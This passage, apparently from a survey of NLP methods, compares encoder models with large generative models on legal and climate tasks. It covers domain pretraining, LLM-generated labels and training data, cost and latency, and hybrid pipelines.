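Llama was clearly better at sorting arguments into types. ModernBERT was slightly better at finding them and, after continued pretraining, at judging whole decisions. But the test set for whole decisions has only 29 cases, so ModernBERT's 8.4-point gain from continued pretraining amounts to two or three decisions.

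Koref and colleagues also tried a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves Llama's own weights unchanged. The score for finding arguments fell from 79.5 to 49.7, barely above the score from always choosing the most common answer. Their settings may have caused the drop, since Alshawi and colleagues fine-tuned a similar Llama this way to extract opinions from laptop reviews, and their model beat the Kimi baseline.

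### Does domain pretraining help large models?

Continued pretraining on court decisions lowered Llama 3.1's scores on two of the three Czech tasks and raised the third by 2.1 points, a gain equivalent to less than one decision. ModernBERT improved on all three, though by only 0.1 points on finding arguments. The results may differ because ModernBERT's original pretraining text was mainly English, while Llama's covered many languages, so ModernBERT may have gained as much from learning Czech as from learning law.

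Kurfalı and colleagues report a second test using ClimateGPT, a version of Llama 2 with further training on climate text. The 13-billion-weight ClimateGPT and the ordinary Llama 2 of the same size each received five examples on each of 20 tasks. ClimateGPT scored higher on ten, lower on seven and the same on three, with an average gain of 0.02. Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model without the climate training, beat ClimateGPT on every task except the net-zero data. For large models, switching to a newer general model improved scores far more than climate training did.

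### Large models as annotators and writers of training data

At the prices in the table above, labelling 5,000 short news items with a large model would cost only about $1.40 to $6.40. The main risk is that an encoder trained on those labels learns the large model's mistakes.

For simple labels the risk seems small. La Cava and colleagues had Gemini tag people, places, dates and other entities in the debates three times, and kept the tags that most runs agreed on. Agreement among three experts who separately annotated a sample was 0.919, where 1 is perfect, and adding Gemini as a fourth annotator lowered it only to 0.900. Replacing Gemini's labels with the experts' raised the fine-tuned model's combined score only from 0.6436 to 0.6448. Stance is harder to label, and people often disagree about it, as in the argument data described earlier.

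A large model can also write new examples of rare labels. Syed and Pedersen's training set had 3,448 answers from presidential interviews, but only 356 were refusals to reply. They had Gemini 3 extract typical phrasings from the rarer classes and place them in new political contexts. This produced 2,672 invented examples, enough to bring each of the three classes to 2,040. In a separate version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 1,086 variants of real answers by replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words.

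| Training data for DeBERTa | Final competition set (237 answers) | Public test set (308 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers only | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| With Claude's variants | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| With Gemini's examples | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The gain on the public test set may not be real. Syed and Pedersen also publish the counts of right and wrong predictions for the Gemini version on that set, and the F1 calculated from them is 0.636, no better than with real answers only. The gain on the final set is larger, but that set contains only 35 refusals.

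Alshawi and colleagues used a large generative model, Llama 3.2 3B, to write a short description of the feeling in each Russian restaurant review, then gave it to the encoder together with the review. On the development set, the error fell from 1.44 to 1.41 for the smaller XLM-R and from 1.48 to 1.43 for the larger one. The method did not significantly improve results in English. If new reviews also need descriptions, the developer has to run the generative model on each one and loses much of the encoder's speed advantage.

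Large models can also write pretraining text. Yu and colleagues had a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model write climate documents based on excerpts from journals and news, then added them to the academic climate text for pretraining ModernBERT. They tried two pretraining schedules and fine-tuned each version ten times. Scores changed significantly in the same direction under both schedules on only one of nine tasks, recognising companies' climate commitments, where they fell by 3.9 and 2.6 points.

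None of these experiments trains an encoder on target posts labelled by a large model and then tests it on human-labelled posts from the same source, which is the case that matters most for transfer.

### Where encoders keep an advantage

RoBERTa's clearest advantage over GPT-4o is its lower cost at high volume. In Valdes Gonzalez's test, an average film review had 333 input tokens and needed a one-token answer. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so a million reviews cost 333 × $2.50 + $10, or about $843. RoBERTa took 0.62 seconds per review on a rented two-processor machine, which comes to $33 per million reviews if the machine is always busy, excluding the cost of labelling. If 2,000 labels cost $1,000 (an invented figure), RoBERTa would become cheaper after about 1.2 million reviews.

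Encoders are also faster on short texts. On the three datasets other than IMDB, their median response times were 98 to 206 milliseconds, compared with 326 to 1,435 for the large models. The paper's tables don't support the claim in its summary that the encoders' response times are one to two orders of magnitude lower. On the long IMDB reviews, GPT-4o took 345 to 395 milliseconds, less than BERT (480) or RoBERTa (622). The encoders ran without a graphics card and would have been faster with one.

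Keeping data private is a weaker reason to choose an encoder than it used to be, because developers can also run open generative models on their own machines. La Cava and colleagues chose small open models partly for this reason. An encoder still needs much less hardware. It also gives a probability for every label, so a developer can send uncertain cases to a person, whereas commercial services often return only the answer.

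In search, an encoder can turn each document into a vector once and compare it with any number of later queries. Prompting a large model with every pair of query and document would take 100 million prompts for 100 queries and a million documents, which would cost $27,600 at the lowest price in the table for short news items. But domain pretraining doesn't always improve search. On a climate task that involved judging whether a passage is relevant to a question, all 21 of Yu and colleagues' climate versions of ModernBERT scored below the original model's 86.7, although the best was within a point.

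Many systems now use both kinds of model. Koref and colleagues use ModernBERT to discard the roughly 85% of each decision's text that contains no legal argument, and Llama to sort the remaining paragraphs by type. A small network uses the counts of each type to judge whether the decision is formalistic. This pipeline scored 83.8, against 82.2 for the best single model, a difference of less than one decision on the test set. ModernBERT missed more than a third of the paragraphs with arguments, but this didn't lower the final score, since running Llama on every paragraph gave 83.2.

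*Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (2026) describes a similar division of work for climate documents. A fine-tuned RoBERTa finds the relevant passages, Mistral 7B rewrites them, and Llama 3.2 3B rates them against set criteria. The developers chose models that could run on consumer graphics cards.
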